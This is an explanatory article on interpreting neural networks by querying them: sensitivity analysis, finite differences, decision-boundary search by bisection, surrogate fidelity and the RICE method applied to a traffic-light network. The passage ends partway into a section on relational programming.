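# Using sensitivity analysis to collect critical input-output pairs that explain a neural network

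## What does it mean to explain a neural network by questioning it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which sort loan applications, X-ray images or road scenes into classes. The people who rely on them often want to know why the network put a case in one class and not another. One family of methods tries to answer that question without examining the network's numbers. An investigator feeds the network chosen inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to those inputs and outputs.

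The choice of inputs largely determines what can be learned from the simpler model. One way to choose them is sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. When a small change flips the network's decision, the inputs on either side of the flip are kept. The network being studied is called the target network, and evaluating it once on a chosen input is called a query.

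### What a trained classifier computes

The computation itself is simple enough to write down. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes a network as layers of small processing units. The units of the first layer hold the features of the case, such as an applicant's income and age. Every later unit $i$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds the results together with a bias $\theta_i$, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

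$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{net}_i}}$$

The last unit produces a number, say 0.83, and a cut-off turns it into a decision, such as "approve" above 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise. With more than two classes, the decision is usually the class whose output unit has the highest activation. The inputs at which the decision changes from one class to another form the decision boundary. A network with no layers between input and output can only produce straight boundaries. Adding these hidden layers allows the boundary to bend.

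Anyone who has the file of weights can carry out this arithmetic, but a weight of −1.7 between unit 12 and unit 40 doesn't explain why a loan was refused. The number of parameters is part of the problem, though probably not the worst part. Craven was writing about networks with hundreds or thousands of parameters; Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, give 62 million for AlexNet, an image classifier that is small by present standards. The effect of one feature can also depend on the values of the others, so no weight has a meaning in isolation. And the concepts that a person would recognise seldom sit in one unit each. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as a proposed explanation of why single units respond to several features.

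Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand networks by examining their internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They point out that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

### From queries to a surrogate

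A surrogate is a simpler, readable model trained to give the same outputs as the target network. Making one takes three steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs. They can be the network's old training examples, or artificial cases that nobody has ever observed.
2. Query the target network on each input and record the output.
3. Fit a readable model (a decision tree, a rule list, a small program) to the recorded pairs of input and output.

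The third step is ordinary machine learning, except that the network's outputs replace the true labels. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) did this with a network of 91,456 parameters that predicts from ten chemical descriptors whether a molecule will block a certain human metabolic enzyme. They fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, and a chemist can follow that tree branch by branch.

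The second step makes the situation unusual. A learning algorithm is normally limited to the labelled examples that already exist, and getting more takes money or time. Here, getting a new label takes one run of the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, saw the advantage of being able to gather information exactly where the learner needs it. However, many deployed systems return only the class and not the number behind it, which is the problem Jiménez and Pujol (2026) start from in *Smoothing the Black-Box*. An applicant who narrowly missed the cut-off gets the same "refuse" as one who missed it by a wide margin.

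Readability limits the third step too. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines the design goal as a weighted sum of two terms, one for how closely the surrogate matches the model on the inputs in use and one for how simple the surrogate is. Simplicity matters because, according to *CGXplain* (2023), existing methods agree closely with the network but often need thousands of rules to do so, which is too many to clarify anything.

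All three steps treat the network as a black box. Researchers have been extracting if-then rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, and they call methods of this kind pedagogical. Decompositional methods instead derive their rules from the network's weights. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the pedagogical approach to Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) and the name to Andrews and colleagues (1995).

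A toy network in Craven's thesis illustrates the difference. It has five yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and it outputs 1 when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. A decompositional method uses the weights and bias directly. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ on and $x_5$ off, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and neither $x_3$ nor $x_4$ can lower it, so "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$" guarantees an output of 1. With a pedagogical method, the investigator has no access to the weights but can submit all 32 input combinations, find that eight return 1, and look for rules that cover those eight. Both methods give the same rules. But a network with thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations, so an investigator using a pedagogical method has to choose which few to submit.

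Pedagogical methods work on any model, including one hosted on someone else's server, but Johansson and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees the surrogate will agree with the network on new inputs. Methods that use the weights can be exact, but each is limited to one type of network and may produce very complex rule sets. The experiments in *CGXplain* suggest that using the weights helps mainly on harder tasks, and that pedagogical methods are good enough on simple ones.

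Surrogates also differ in how far they are meant to reach. A global surrogate should hold over the whole input space. A local surrogate should hold only near one input, and LIME, which explains a single prediction with a simple linear model, is the best-known example. Zhang and colleagues treat the distinction as a sliding scale, with rules that cover a group of similar inputs somewhere in the middle. A global surrogate is the more ambitious product, but it can smooth over regions in which the network behaves differently from elsewhere. (Readers who go back to the older literature should beware of the vocabulary: in Craven's thesis a "local" method is one that extracts rules unit by unit from inside the network.)

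### Fidelity is not accuracy

Write $f$ for the target network, $g$ for the surrogate and $D$ for a stated reference set of inputs. Fidelity is the share of inputs in $D$ on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(g; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g(x) = f(x)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they do not. Accuracy has the same form, with the true label $y$ in place of $f(x)$, while fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the network. An explanation needs fidelity, so the surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes.

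The results of Craven and Shavlik show how far the two can differ. They extracted decision trees from networks trained on four two-class tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA at which the reading of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and guessing the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They report accuracy and fidelity on held-out test examples, from which we can calculate what share of the network's errors each tree repeats. On a two-class task, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. So if the network errs on a share $e_f$ of the cases, the tree errs on a share $e_g$, and they disagree on a share $d$, then both err on a share $(e_f + e_g - d)/2$. The last column of the table divides that by $e_f$.

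| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

The promoter tree is a better predictor than the heart-disease tree by almost six points, but it is a much worse explanation of its network because it gives the correct answer for most of the examples the network gets wrong. It is therefore little help in finding out why the network fails. *NN2Rules* (2022) lists the ability to investigate a network's errors as an advantage of a surrogate with complete fidelity.

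Jiménez and Pujol study copying as a way to maintain old models, and they count it as a benefit that their copies smooth out small irregularities in the original's boundary. In an explanation, this smoothing would be a defect, because the irregularities are part of what the network does. High fidelity to the network is also no evidence that a surrogate has captured how the world works. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates of regression networks that closely matched the originals but, in several cases, predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

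A fidelity figure also means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Craven used held-out real examples, so agreement counts most where cases actually occur. Jiménez and Pujol used a large uniform sample of the region of interest, so areas where cases are rare count as much as areas where they are common. Agreement on every possible input is a much stronger requirement than either, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes it from agreement on a finite set of points.

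### A loan threshold and a critical pair

Suppose a bank's network approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is above 42,000 and refuses it otherwise. The investigator does not know this and can only submit incomes. The network refuses an income of 41,900 and approves one of 42,100. If the network has a single threshold, these two queries show that it lies between those figures.

Now suppose a hundred queries all use incomes below 20,000, and all return refusals. These answers fit a threshold of 42,000, but they fit 25,000, 900,000 or a network that refuses everybody equally well. "Refuse everybody" is the simplest surrogate for these answers, and its fidelity on the hundred queries is 100%. On incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100,000, its fidelity is 42%, while a surrogate with a cut-off anywhere between 41,900 and 42,100 would score at least 99.9%.

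The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the two queries, because somebody had to know to look near 42,000, and finding that place takes queries too. Craven discusses two standard alternatives, drawing inputs uniformly from the input space or drawing them to resemble real data, but both have weaknesses. A hundred evenly spaced incomes between 0 and 100,000 would leave a gap of about 1,000 around the threshold, five times as wide as the gap that two well-placed queries leave. How well imitating real data works would depend on who applies to the bank. If nearly all past applicants earned less than 20,000, it would reproduce the hundred useless queries.

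The two incomes and the decisions they received form a critical pair, meaning two neighbouring inputs that receive different decisions, recorded with their outputs. In symbols, it is a pair of records $(x, f(x))$ and $(x', f(x'))$ where $f(x) \neq f(x')$ and $x$ and $x'$ are no further apart than a chosen step, here 200. *Why did you do that?* (Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) introduced RICE, a method that turns such records into a readable program. The paper uses the similar term "critical input-output pair" for one input with its output, so two of these records, one from each side of a flip, form one critical pair.

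A counterfactual is an input close to a given one that receives a different decision. Each input in a critical pair is a counterfactual for the other. But people usually ask for a counterfactual to their own input, however far it is from a different decision. An applicant who is rejected with an income of 25,000 would find it useful to know that they needed just over 42,000, though those two incomes are much too far apart to form a critical pair.

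With income as the only feature, the decision boundary is a single point, and one critical pair is enough to locate it. Adding the applicant's debts as a second feature makes the boundary a line or a curve. One pair then locates only one place on the boundary, and locating the rest takes more pairs.

Even in the one-feature case, a critical pair leaves most of the input space unexamined. The network might refuse again above 500,000, perhaps because no such applicant appeared in its training data, and no query near 42,000 would reveal it. Coverage is how much of the input space, and how many of its separate decision regions, the probing has reached. Greater coverage generally takes more queries; Jiménez and Pujol allowed up to a million artificial inputs for tasks with no more than 60 features. Coverage also competes with faithfulness, the degree to which the surrogate matches the network.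 Fidelity measures the countable part of faithfulness, but *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that two models can agree in their outputs and still arrive at them in different ways. If the number of queries is fixed, using more of them to narrow the gap around 42,000 leaves fewer for exploring inputs above 500,000, and a surrogate that follows every region the probing finds may grow too long for anyone to read.

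## How does sensitivity analysis find a decision boundary?

The incomes of 41,900 and 42,100 made a useful pair only because the bank's threshold lay between them. An investigator who does not know the threshold needs a sign that a boundary is near, or a procedure that closes in on one. The traditional sign is sensitivity, which is how much the target network's output changes when an input changes slightly. Sensitivity is usually highest near a boundary, but not always, so when collecting critical pairs it is safer to look for a changed decision.

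### Derivatives and finite differences

Write $o(x)$ for the number that the network produces for an input $x$, and $f(x)$ for the decision that follows from it. An investigator who has the weights can calculate the sensitivity exactly, as the derivative of $o$ with respect to one feature $x_i$. For a network with one hidden layer, Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, gives a formula that comes to this when there is a single output:

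$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i} = o' \sum_j w_j\, y_j'\, v_{ji}$$

Here $v_{ji}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight from that hidden unit to the output. $y_j'$ and $o'$ are the slopes of the squashing function at the current activations of the hidden unit and the output unit. The formula multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from the feature to the output, then adds the products. The weights stay fixed after training but the slopes vary from case to case, so the same network can be very sensitive to income for one applicant and hardly sensitive to it for another.

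An investigator without the weights can estimate the same quantity by querying the network. Klimasauskas explained the method to programmers in *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991). The investigator adds a small amount $\delta$ to one feature and queries the network, then subtracts $\delta$ from the feature's original value and queries again. The estimate is the difference between the two outputs divided by $2\delta$, the total change in the feature.

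$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{o(x + \delta e_i) - o(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $e_i$ is a one-unit step in feature $i$ alone. The finite difference takes two queries per feature, so a case with 20 features takes 40 queries.

His example is a hypothetical credit network that gives an applicant a score of 0.30, where anything below 0.5 means refusal. Ten per cent more income raises the score to 0.60, and ten per cent less lowers it to 0.15. Cutting expenses by ten per cent gives 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting gives 0.31. Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal. If ten per cent counts as a small step, the original application and the same application with ten per cent more income also form a critical pair. The expenses test does not produce one, because 0.40 is still a refusal.

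Most early users of sensitivity analysis wanted to know which inputs matter, not where the decision boundary lies. Zurada used it to delete redundant inputs. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes a study of a nuclear power plant in which Guo and Uhrig averaged the derivatives over all input patterns to rank the measurements by their influence on the plant's heat rate. Such rankings can mislead because positive and negative derivatives cancel in the average. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) therefore reports the standard deviation and mean square of the derivatives alongside the mean. It also recommends normalising the inputs first, because changing an input's unit from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies its derivative by a thousand.

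Averaging also discards the location of each measurement, which is needed to find a boundary. In *Semantic extraction using neural network modelling and sensitivity analysis*, Goh (1993) used sensitivity both to rank inputs and to determine decision boundaries. The test cases included a simple credit-rating system.

### Why the slope peaks at the boundary

The connection between slope and boundary is easiest to see in a network with no hidden layer. Its output is $o = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the squashing function. Differentiating gives

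$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i} = w_i\, o\,(1 - o)$$

The product $o(1-o)$ is largest at $o = 0.5$, which is also the cut-off between the two decisions. With a weight of 10, the slope falls away quickly on either side:

| Output $o$ | Distance from the boundary along $x_i$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 1.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

A finite difference blurs this peak, and a larger step blurs it more. A step of 0.1 to each side of the boundary gives an estimate of 2.31, while a step of 0.5 to each side gives 0.99. But if the system returns only a class, very small steps show no change almost everywhere, because the output changes only when the step straddles the boundary. Klimasauskas recommends enlarging the step whenever small changes in the inputs have little or no effect.

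Klimasauskas also trained a small network on data with sharp boundaries and mapped its sensitivity across the input space. The output was most sensitive to the first input when that input was between 0.45 and 0.55, and to the second when it was between 0.25 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.8. The output switched between 0 and 1 in these ranges. But near each boundary, the network was also somewhat sensitive to inputs that should have made no difference there. Klimasauskas attributes this to training, which builds the output from overlapping humps and leaves the boundaries a little lumpy.

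### Plotting sensitivity against each input

*Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Engelbrecht, 1999) turned the idea into a procedure for locating boundaries. Engelbrecht distinguishes two kinds. An axis-parallel boundary has the form $x_i = c$, like a fixed income threshold. A non-axis-parallel boundary depends on at least one other feature, like an income threshold that rises with the applicant's debts.

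His formal definitions assume that each output takes only two values, and both rest on a change of decision. There is an axis-parallel boundary between $x_i$ and $x_i + \Delta x_i$ if

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) \neq f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \Delta x_i, \ldots, x_n)$$

for a small $\Delta x_i$. These two inputs are a critical pair in which only one feature differs. A non-axis-parallel boundary spans a range of $x_i$ if such flips occur for values throughout that range. Read literally, the first definition also fits any single point on a slanted boundary, so the real difference is how far the flips spread along the feature.

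The procedure uses derivatives instead of testing for flips. Engelbrecht justifies this with a first-order approximation, $o(x + \Delta x_i e_i) \approx o(x) + \Delta x_i\, \partial o / \partial x_i$, which implies that a larger derivative makes a small step more likely to change the output's class. He calculates the derivative of each output with respect to each input for every training example. He then draws a scatter plot for each combination of input and output, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and the derivative on the vertical. A peak suggests an axis-parallel boundary, and a run of similar high values suggests a slanted one.

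One of his artificial tasks has both kinds. An example belongs to class 1 if $x_1 \geq 0.7$, or if $x_1 \leq 0.3$ and $x_2 > -0.2 - x_1$. After 200 passes through 400 examples, the plots for a network with four hidden units had peaks near $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_1 = 0.3$, and a plateau for $x_1$ between about −0.8 and 0.3. Similar plots for the hidden units showed which unit produced each boundary. One hidden unit was insensitive everywhere and contributed no boundary.

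The circle task shows how much a plot of one input can leave out about a decision boundary. One class contains the points inside a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin, and the other contains the rest of a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Engelbrecht trained a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output on 250 examples. After 50 passes, the plot for $x_2$ had two peaks, but the plot for $x_1$ had none. After 500 passes, the plot for $x_1$ also had two peaks, at about −0.45 and 0.48. He interprets these peaks as axis-parallel boundaries close to the theoretical values of −0.5 and 0.5.

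However, a circle has no axis-parallel boundary, and by his second definition its boundary spans the whole range from −0.5 to 0.5. The peaks come from the circle's geometry. If the output depends only on the distance from the centre, its derivative with respect to $x_1$ at a point on the circle is proportional to $x_1$. The derivative is therefore largest in magnitude at the left and right edges, where a step in $x_1$ crosses the circle at a right angle, and zero at the top and bottom, where the step is tangent to the circle. Anyone who used −0.5 and 0.5 as thresholds for both inputs would reconstruct a square with an area of 1 instead of a circle with an area of 0.785. If the network had learned the circle perfectly, this surrogate would have a fidelity of about 95% on points spread evenly over the input square, and every disagreement would lie in the corners of the reconstructed square.

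Thresholds read from the plots can still improve rules. In the iris data, a standard set of measurements of three flower species, the plots for one species showed boundaries for petal length and petal width but not for the other two measurements. Engelbrecht reports that using these thresholds in a rule-extraction algorithm raised the accuracy of the extracted rules by 2%. His test set for the iris network held 50 flowers, and on a set of that size a 2% gain would be one flower.

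The plots also contain only the examples the investigator already has, so a boundary in a region of the input space without examples produces no peak. A plot of one input reveals less the more the inputs interact. van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2002) consider sensitivity analysis useful for some networks with relatively few inputs, but warn that in strongly nonlinear networks its results hold for only a small part of the input space.

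### Do examples near the boundary carry most of the information?

Collecting critical pairs makes sense only if inputs near the boundary are worth more to a learner than inputs elsewhere. Engelbrecht tested a version of this claim with SASLA, the Sensitivity Analysis Selective Learning Algorithm. SASLA trains the network itself on true labels, so it is not a way of making surrogates, but it chooses its examples by sensitivity. It works as follows:

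1. Train on all the examples for one pass.
2. For every example, calculate the derivative of each output with respect to each input. Combine the derivatives for each output into one figure, and take the largest figure as the example's informativeness.
3. Keep the examples whose informativeness is high enough relative to the average. A constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets the cut-off: at 1 every example stays, and lower values keep fewer.
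4. Train on the examples kept, then return to step 2 with the full set, so that a discarded example can come back if the boundary moves.

On the circle task, 68 of the 250 examples remained after 500 passes, most of them around the circle. SASLA needed 20,378 presentations of an example to reach 90% accuracy on test data, compared with 35,768 for training on the full set. Engelbrecht also compared the two methods on seven real data sets with $\beta = 0.9$, averaging over 50 runs of each. The last column gives the difference in the total number of calculations, including those SASLA uses to choose examples.

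| Data set | Test accuracy, SASLA | Test accuracy, full set | Examples still in use at the end | Calculations, SASLA minus full set (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93.7% | 92.0% | 64 of 480 | −691 |
| Diabetes | 60.9% | 60.5% | 304 of 560 | −6,489 |
| Iris | 93.9% | 94.8% | 23 of 120 | −172 |
| Wine | 98.9% | 99.5% | 78 of 142 | −33 |
| Glass | 70.9% | 74.6% | 131 of 172 | +177 |
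| Hepatitis | 77.6% | 75.9% | 47 of 123 | −39 |
| Thyroid | 92.8% | 94.7% | 2,707 of 4,000 | −265 |

Engelbrecht describes the accuracies as approximately equal, but his 95% confidence intervals for the differences are slightly less favourable to SASLA. SASLA did better on breast cancer, training on the full set did better on wine, glass and thyroid, and the intervals for the other three problems include zero. The savings in computation are mostly large, but the interval for the saving on thyroid includes zero, and on glass the training set shrank so slowly that choosing the examples took more computation than it saved. Still, the breast cancer network did slightly better even though its training set shrank by 87%, which is good evidence that many examples far from a boundary are dispensable.

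Concentrating more on the boundary lowered test accuracy. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.1 cut the number of glass examples from 131 to 69 and accuracy from 70.9% to 57.1%. Accuracy on wine fell less, from 98.9% to 96.2%. Engelbrecht also tried the simpler policy of training only on examples that the network still got wrong, which reached 60.8% on glass and 91.0% on wine. He prefers SASLA because of this comparison, but it doesn't separate the effect of which examples a method keeps from the effect of how many. The simpler policy kept 68 glass examples, and SASLA was less accurate with 69. A comparison with equally many randomly chosen examples would separate the two effects, but he relies on earlier studies by others for that.

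### Steep slopes without a flip, and flips without a steep slope

High sensitivity and a changed decision can come apart in both directions. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$o(x) = \sigma\big(-4 + 3.5\,\sigma(40(x - 0.3)) + \sigma(4(x - 0.7))\big)$$

The network's output rises from 0.02 at $x = 0.2$ to 0.44 at $x = 0.45$, and its slope reaches about 4.8 near $x = 0.32$. Every input in that range gets the same decision because the output stays below 0.5. The output crosses 0.5 only at $x = 0.7$, where the slope is 0.25. A sensitivity plot would therefore have its highest peak near $x = 0.32$ and barely show the decision boundary at $x = 0.7$.

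The same problem arises when comparing networks, or different regions of one network. If the weight in the earlier logistic formula is 0.2, the derivative on the boundary is 0.05. If the weight is 10, the derivative is about 0.1 even at an output of 0.99, where the decision is clear. No single cut-off for "high" sensitivity would work for both networks.

Engelbrecht assumes two-valued outputs, which he approximates with a steep squashing function at the output. This assumption limits the first of these errors, because an output that jumps between 0 and 1 cannot rise steeply and stop short of the threshold. But an investigator explaining somebody else's network cannot assume that its outputs are close to two-valued.

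Comparing decisions directly avoids both errors. We query two neighbouring inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and keep them if $f(x) \neq f(x')$. This test needs no weights or numerical scores. It also works unchanged with more than two classes, where the decision can change because one output overtakes another while neither is near 0.5. However, if both inputs are refused, the decisions alone don't indicate which change to try next, whereas a score that rises from 0.30 to 0.40 suggests that a larger change of the same kind might succeed. When scores are available, it makes sense to use them to choose which inputs to query, and to keep the pairs whose decisions differ.

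### Closing in by bisection

Once an investigator has two inputs with different decisions, however far apart, finding a critical pair between them is routine. The method is bisection:

1. Take an input $a$ and an input $b$ with $f(a) \neq f(b)$.
2. Query the midpoint $m = (a + b)/2$.
3. If $f(m) = f(a)$, replace $a$ with $m$. Otherwise replace $b$ with $m$.
4. Repeat until $a$ and $b$ are no further apart than the chosen step.

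At every stage, the two ends have different decisions, so a boundary lies between them. In the bank example, suppose the investigator starts from a refused applicant with an income of 20,000 and an approved one with 80,000, and wants a pair whose incomes differ by no more than 200.

| Query | Income | Decision | A boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | approve | 20,000 and 50,000 |
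| 2 | 35,000 | refuse | 35,000 and 50,000 |
| 3 | 42,500 | approve | 35,000 and 42,500 |
| 4 | 38,750 | refuse | 38,750 and 42,500 |
| 5 | 40,625 | refuse | 40,625 and 42,500 |
| 6 | 41,563 | refuse | 41,563 and 42,500 |
| 7 | 42,031 | approve | 41,563 and 42,031 |
| 8 | 41,797 | refuse | 41,797 and 42,031 |
| 9 | 41,914 | refuse | 41,914 and 42,031 |

Each query halves the gap, so $k$ queries shrink a starting gap of $D$ to $D/2^k$. Nine queries reduce a gap of 60,000 to about 117. Evenly spaced queries would need 299 incomes between the two starting points to guarantee a gap of 200.

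With several features, $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers and the midpoint is the average of $a$ and $b$ for each feature, so the search follows the straight line between the two cases. The number of queries depends on the length of that line, not the number of features. Starting points are often easy to find, since any past refusal and any past approval will work if the network still decides them the same way. An investigator with only one case can enlarge a change step by step until the decision flips, as Klimasauskas suggests, and then bisect back towards the original.

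Bisection finds only one boundary crossing per line. If the bank's network approved incomes from 42,000 to 500,000, refused those from 500,000 to 900,000 and approved everything above that, a line from 20,000 to a million would cross three boundaries, and bisection would find one of them. If the line instead ran from one approved range to the other, bisection could not start, because both ends would have the same output. The crossing it finds is also seldom the boundary point nearest to either end, and someone explaining a single prediction usually wants the nearest one. Some inputs also have no midpoint, such as whether an applicant rents or owns a home.

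Other searches use the network's weights. Engelbrecht describes a method by Hwang and colleagues that fixes a target output and adjusts the input by gradient descent until the network produces it. If the target is the cut-off, the search moves toward the boundary itself, so the investigator doesn't mistake a steep slope for a boundary. The method can still miss boundaries if the investigator samples too few target outputs.

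### Changing one input at a time

The smallest possible change to a set of yes-or-no features is to flip one of them. Methods for continuous features also commonly change one feature at a time. Baron describes an early example, Saito and Nakano's RN method. It starts from an example the network classifies as positive and moves one feature up and down until the decision changes. After doing this for every feature, it joins the resulting ranges with "and" to form a rule.

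On the circle task, this search starts from the centre and gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for each input, the same square that the sensitivity peaks suggested. The point (0.45, 0.45) satisfies the rule but lies outside the circle, and the search never reached it because it never moved both inputs together. The RN method has a second stage that corrects such errors by cutting out regions around negative examples that the rule wrongly covers, so it repairs the rule only where such examples exist.

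A more serious failure occurs with the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when both of its yes-or-no inputs are 1. Flipping either input from (0,0) gives (1,0) or (0,1), and the output stays 0. An investigator who tested only (0,0) would conclude that neither input matters, although both do. Klimasauskas warns that an input whose small changes have no effect may have a very large effect in combination with other values.

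Of the other three starting points, (1,0) and (0,1) each have one flip that changes the output, and (1,1) has two. But the share of useful starting points shrinks quickly as the condition gains parts. If the output is 1 only when $k$ inputs are all 1, a single flip can change it only from the starting point with no zeros or from one of the $k$ starting points with exactly one zero. That makes $k + 1$ useful starting points out of $2^k$. For a condition with ten parts, it is 11 out of 1,024, so about 99% of randomly chosen starting points would reveal nothing.

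Numerical scores also help here because they reveal changes that the class alone hides. A network can compute AND with weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −15. Its output at (0,0) is about 0.0000003, and flipping either input raises it to 0.0067. Both scores round to zero, which means "no", and the derivative at (0,0) is also practically zero. But the score has risen by a factor of about 22,000, and a logarithmic scale clearly shows that each input pushes the output towards "yes".

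In that case the investigator has to start from many different inputs or change several features together. RICE does the first by sweeping a grid of inputs. The second soon requires too many trials. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are 30 single flips, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to try from each starting point, and all of these can still miss a condition with four parts.

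## How are critical input-output pairs turned into a readable program?

A critical pair locates one spot on the decision boundary. A list of such spots is not yet an explanation, because something still has to turn it into a rule. RICE gives that job to a program synthesiser, which is software that writes programs. The name stands for Rule Induction of CNP Explanations, and CNP is the small programming language in which the synthesiser writes. Paçacı and colleagues divide the method into three stages:

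1. Probing: query the trained network systematically and record the inputs at which its output changes sharply.
2. Synthesis: pass the recorded inputs and outputs to a synthesiser called CNPInduce, which searches for a program that reproduces them.
3. Validation: translate the program into logic or English and inspect it in place of the network.

The method was demonstrated on a network that decides whether a self-driving car should stop or go at a traffic light. The example is small enough to check by hand, and doing so reveals a mistake in the published explanation.

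### Twelve examples from a traffic light

The network has four inputs. Three of them are 1 or 0 depending on whether the red, amber and green lights are on, and the fourth is the distance to the lights, scaled so that 0 to 1 covers 0 to 100 metres. Two hidden layers of 11 units each lead to a single output, where 1 means go and 0 means stop. Paçacı and colleagues generated 50,000 samples from a rule of their own, added 2% noise to the labels, and kept 5,000 samples for testing. The rule was:

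- On red, stop if the lights are less than 60 m away, otherwise go.
- On amber, stop if they are between 10 m and 80 m away, otherwise go. (A car closer than 10 m is too close to stop.)
- On green, go.

Accuracy was above 96% in all ten training runs and reached 99.7% in the best one. The network saved for probing had 99% accuracy.

For each of the three lights, the probe queries the network at distances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, making 101 queries per light and 303 in all. It rounds each output to 0 or 1 and looks for changes in the rounded output. Paçacı and colleagues define a critical example as a point where the derivative exceeds an arbitrary threshold, but their code rounds first, so it compares decisions. A steep slope that does not cross the rounding cut-off therefore doesn't count. Bisection would need fewer queries on red, but it could not start from the two ends of the amber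 range because both are "go".

The probe recorded twelve examples:

| Light | Recorded distances and decisions | Critical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.00 stop, 0.59 stop, 0.60 go, 1.00 go | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Amber | 0.00 go, 0.08 go, 0.09 stop, 0.78 stop, 0.79 go, 1.00 go | 0.08 and 0.09; 0.78 and 0.79 |
| Green | 0.00 go, 1.00 go | none |

Six of the twelve examples form three critical pairs. The other six are the end points of the three sweeps. They don't meet the definition of a critical example because no decision changes at an end point, but without them there would be no record of green.

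Reducing the 303 answers to twelve loses no information if we know how the probe works. The probe checked every distance on the grid, so wherever two successive records for a light show the same decision, every grid distance between them got that decision too. The synthesiser doesn't have this information. In the code that Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues published, it loads a file from the probing script that contains the twelve examples and a list of the numbers that occur in them. The file doesn't record that the probe also tried 0.30 on red and found nothing unusual there.

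### The network's amber zone is not the one in the training rule

On red, the recorded flip agrees with the training rule, which changes from stop to go at 0.60. On amber, the rule has the car stop from 0.10 to 0.80, but the network switches to stop between 0.08 and 0.09 and back to go between 0.78 and 0.79. Its stopping zone is about the right width but lies one or two metres too close to the lights. Contrary to the rule, the network brakes at 9 m and drives on at 79 m.

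These narrow strips may contain most of the network's mistakes. Together they cover 2 to 4 of the 100 metres on amber. If the three lights are equally common, that is 0.7% to 1.3% of all inputs, close to the network's error rate of about 1%. Unlike the accuracy figure, the two amber pairs show where the errors are, to within a metre.

The label noise makes this estimate less certain, and Paçacı and colleagues don't explain how they added it. If they had flipped 2% of all 50,000 labels at random, even a perfect copy of the rule would score only about 98% on the test examples. An accuracy of 99.7% therefore suggests that the noise was milder or that the test labels were clean.

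The probe doesn't use the training rule, so it records what the network does, not what its makers intended. We can compare the two in this experiment because Paçacı and colleagues wrote the rule themselves. With real driving data there would be no written rule, and the pairs would be the best available evidence of where the network brakes.

### Running an interpreter backwards

CNPInduce comes from inductive logic programming. *Inductive Logic Programming as Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Morel, 2023) describes the field's aim as learning relational programs automatically from examples of inputs and outputs. Cropper and Dumančić (2022) contrast the field with the usual kind of machine learning, which starts from a table with one row per example. A neural network learner turns this table into a table of weights. In inductive logic programming, the data and the result are both sets of logical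 rules, which is why a person can read the result.

CNPInduce is relational, which is key to how it works. A function takes inputs and returns an output, whereas a relation only states which inputs and outputs belong together, so any of them can be the unknown. Linköping University's *Relational Programming* explains this difference for students. *A Unified Approach to Solving Seven Programming Problems (Functional Pearl)* (2017) starts with the simple example of joining two lists. As a function, it joins (a, b) and (c) into (a, b, c). As a relation, it can also start from (a, b, c) and find the four pairs of lists that would produce it, including the two pairs in which one list is empty.

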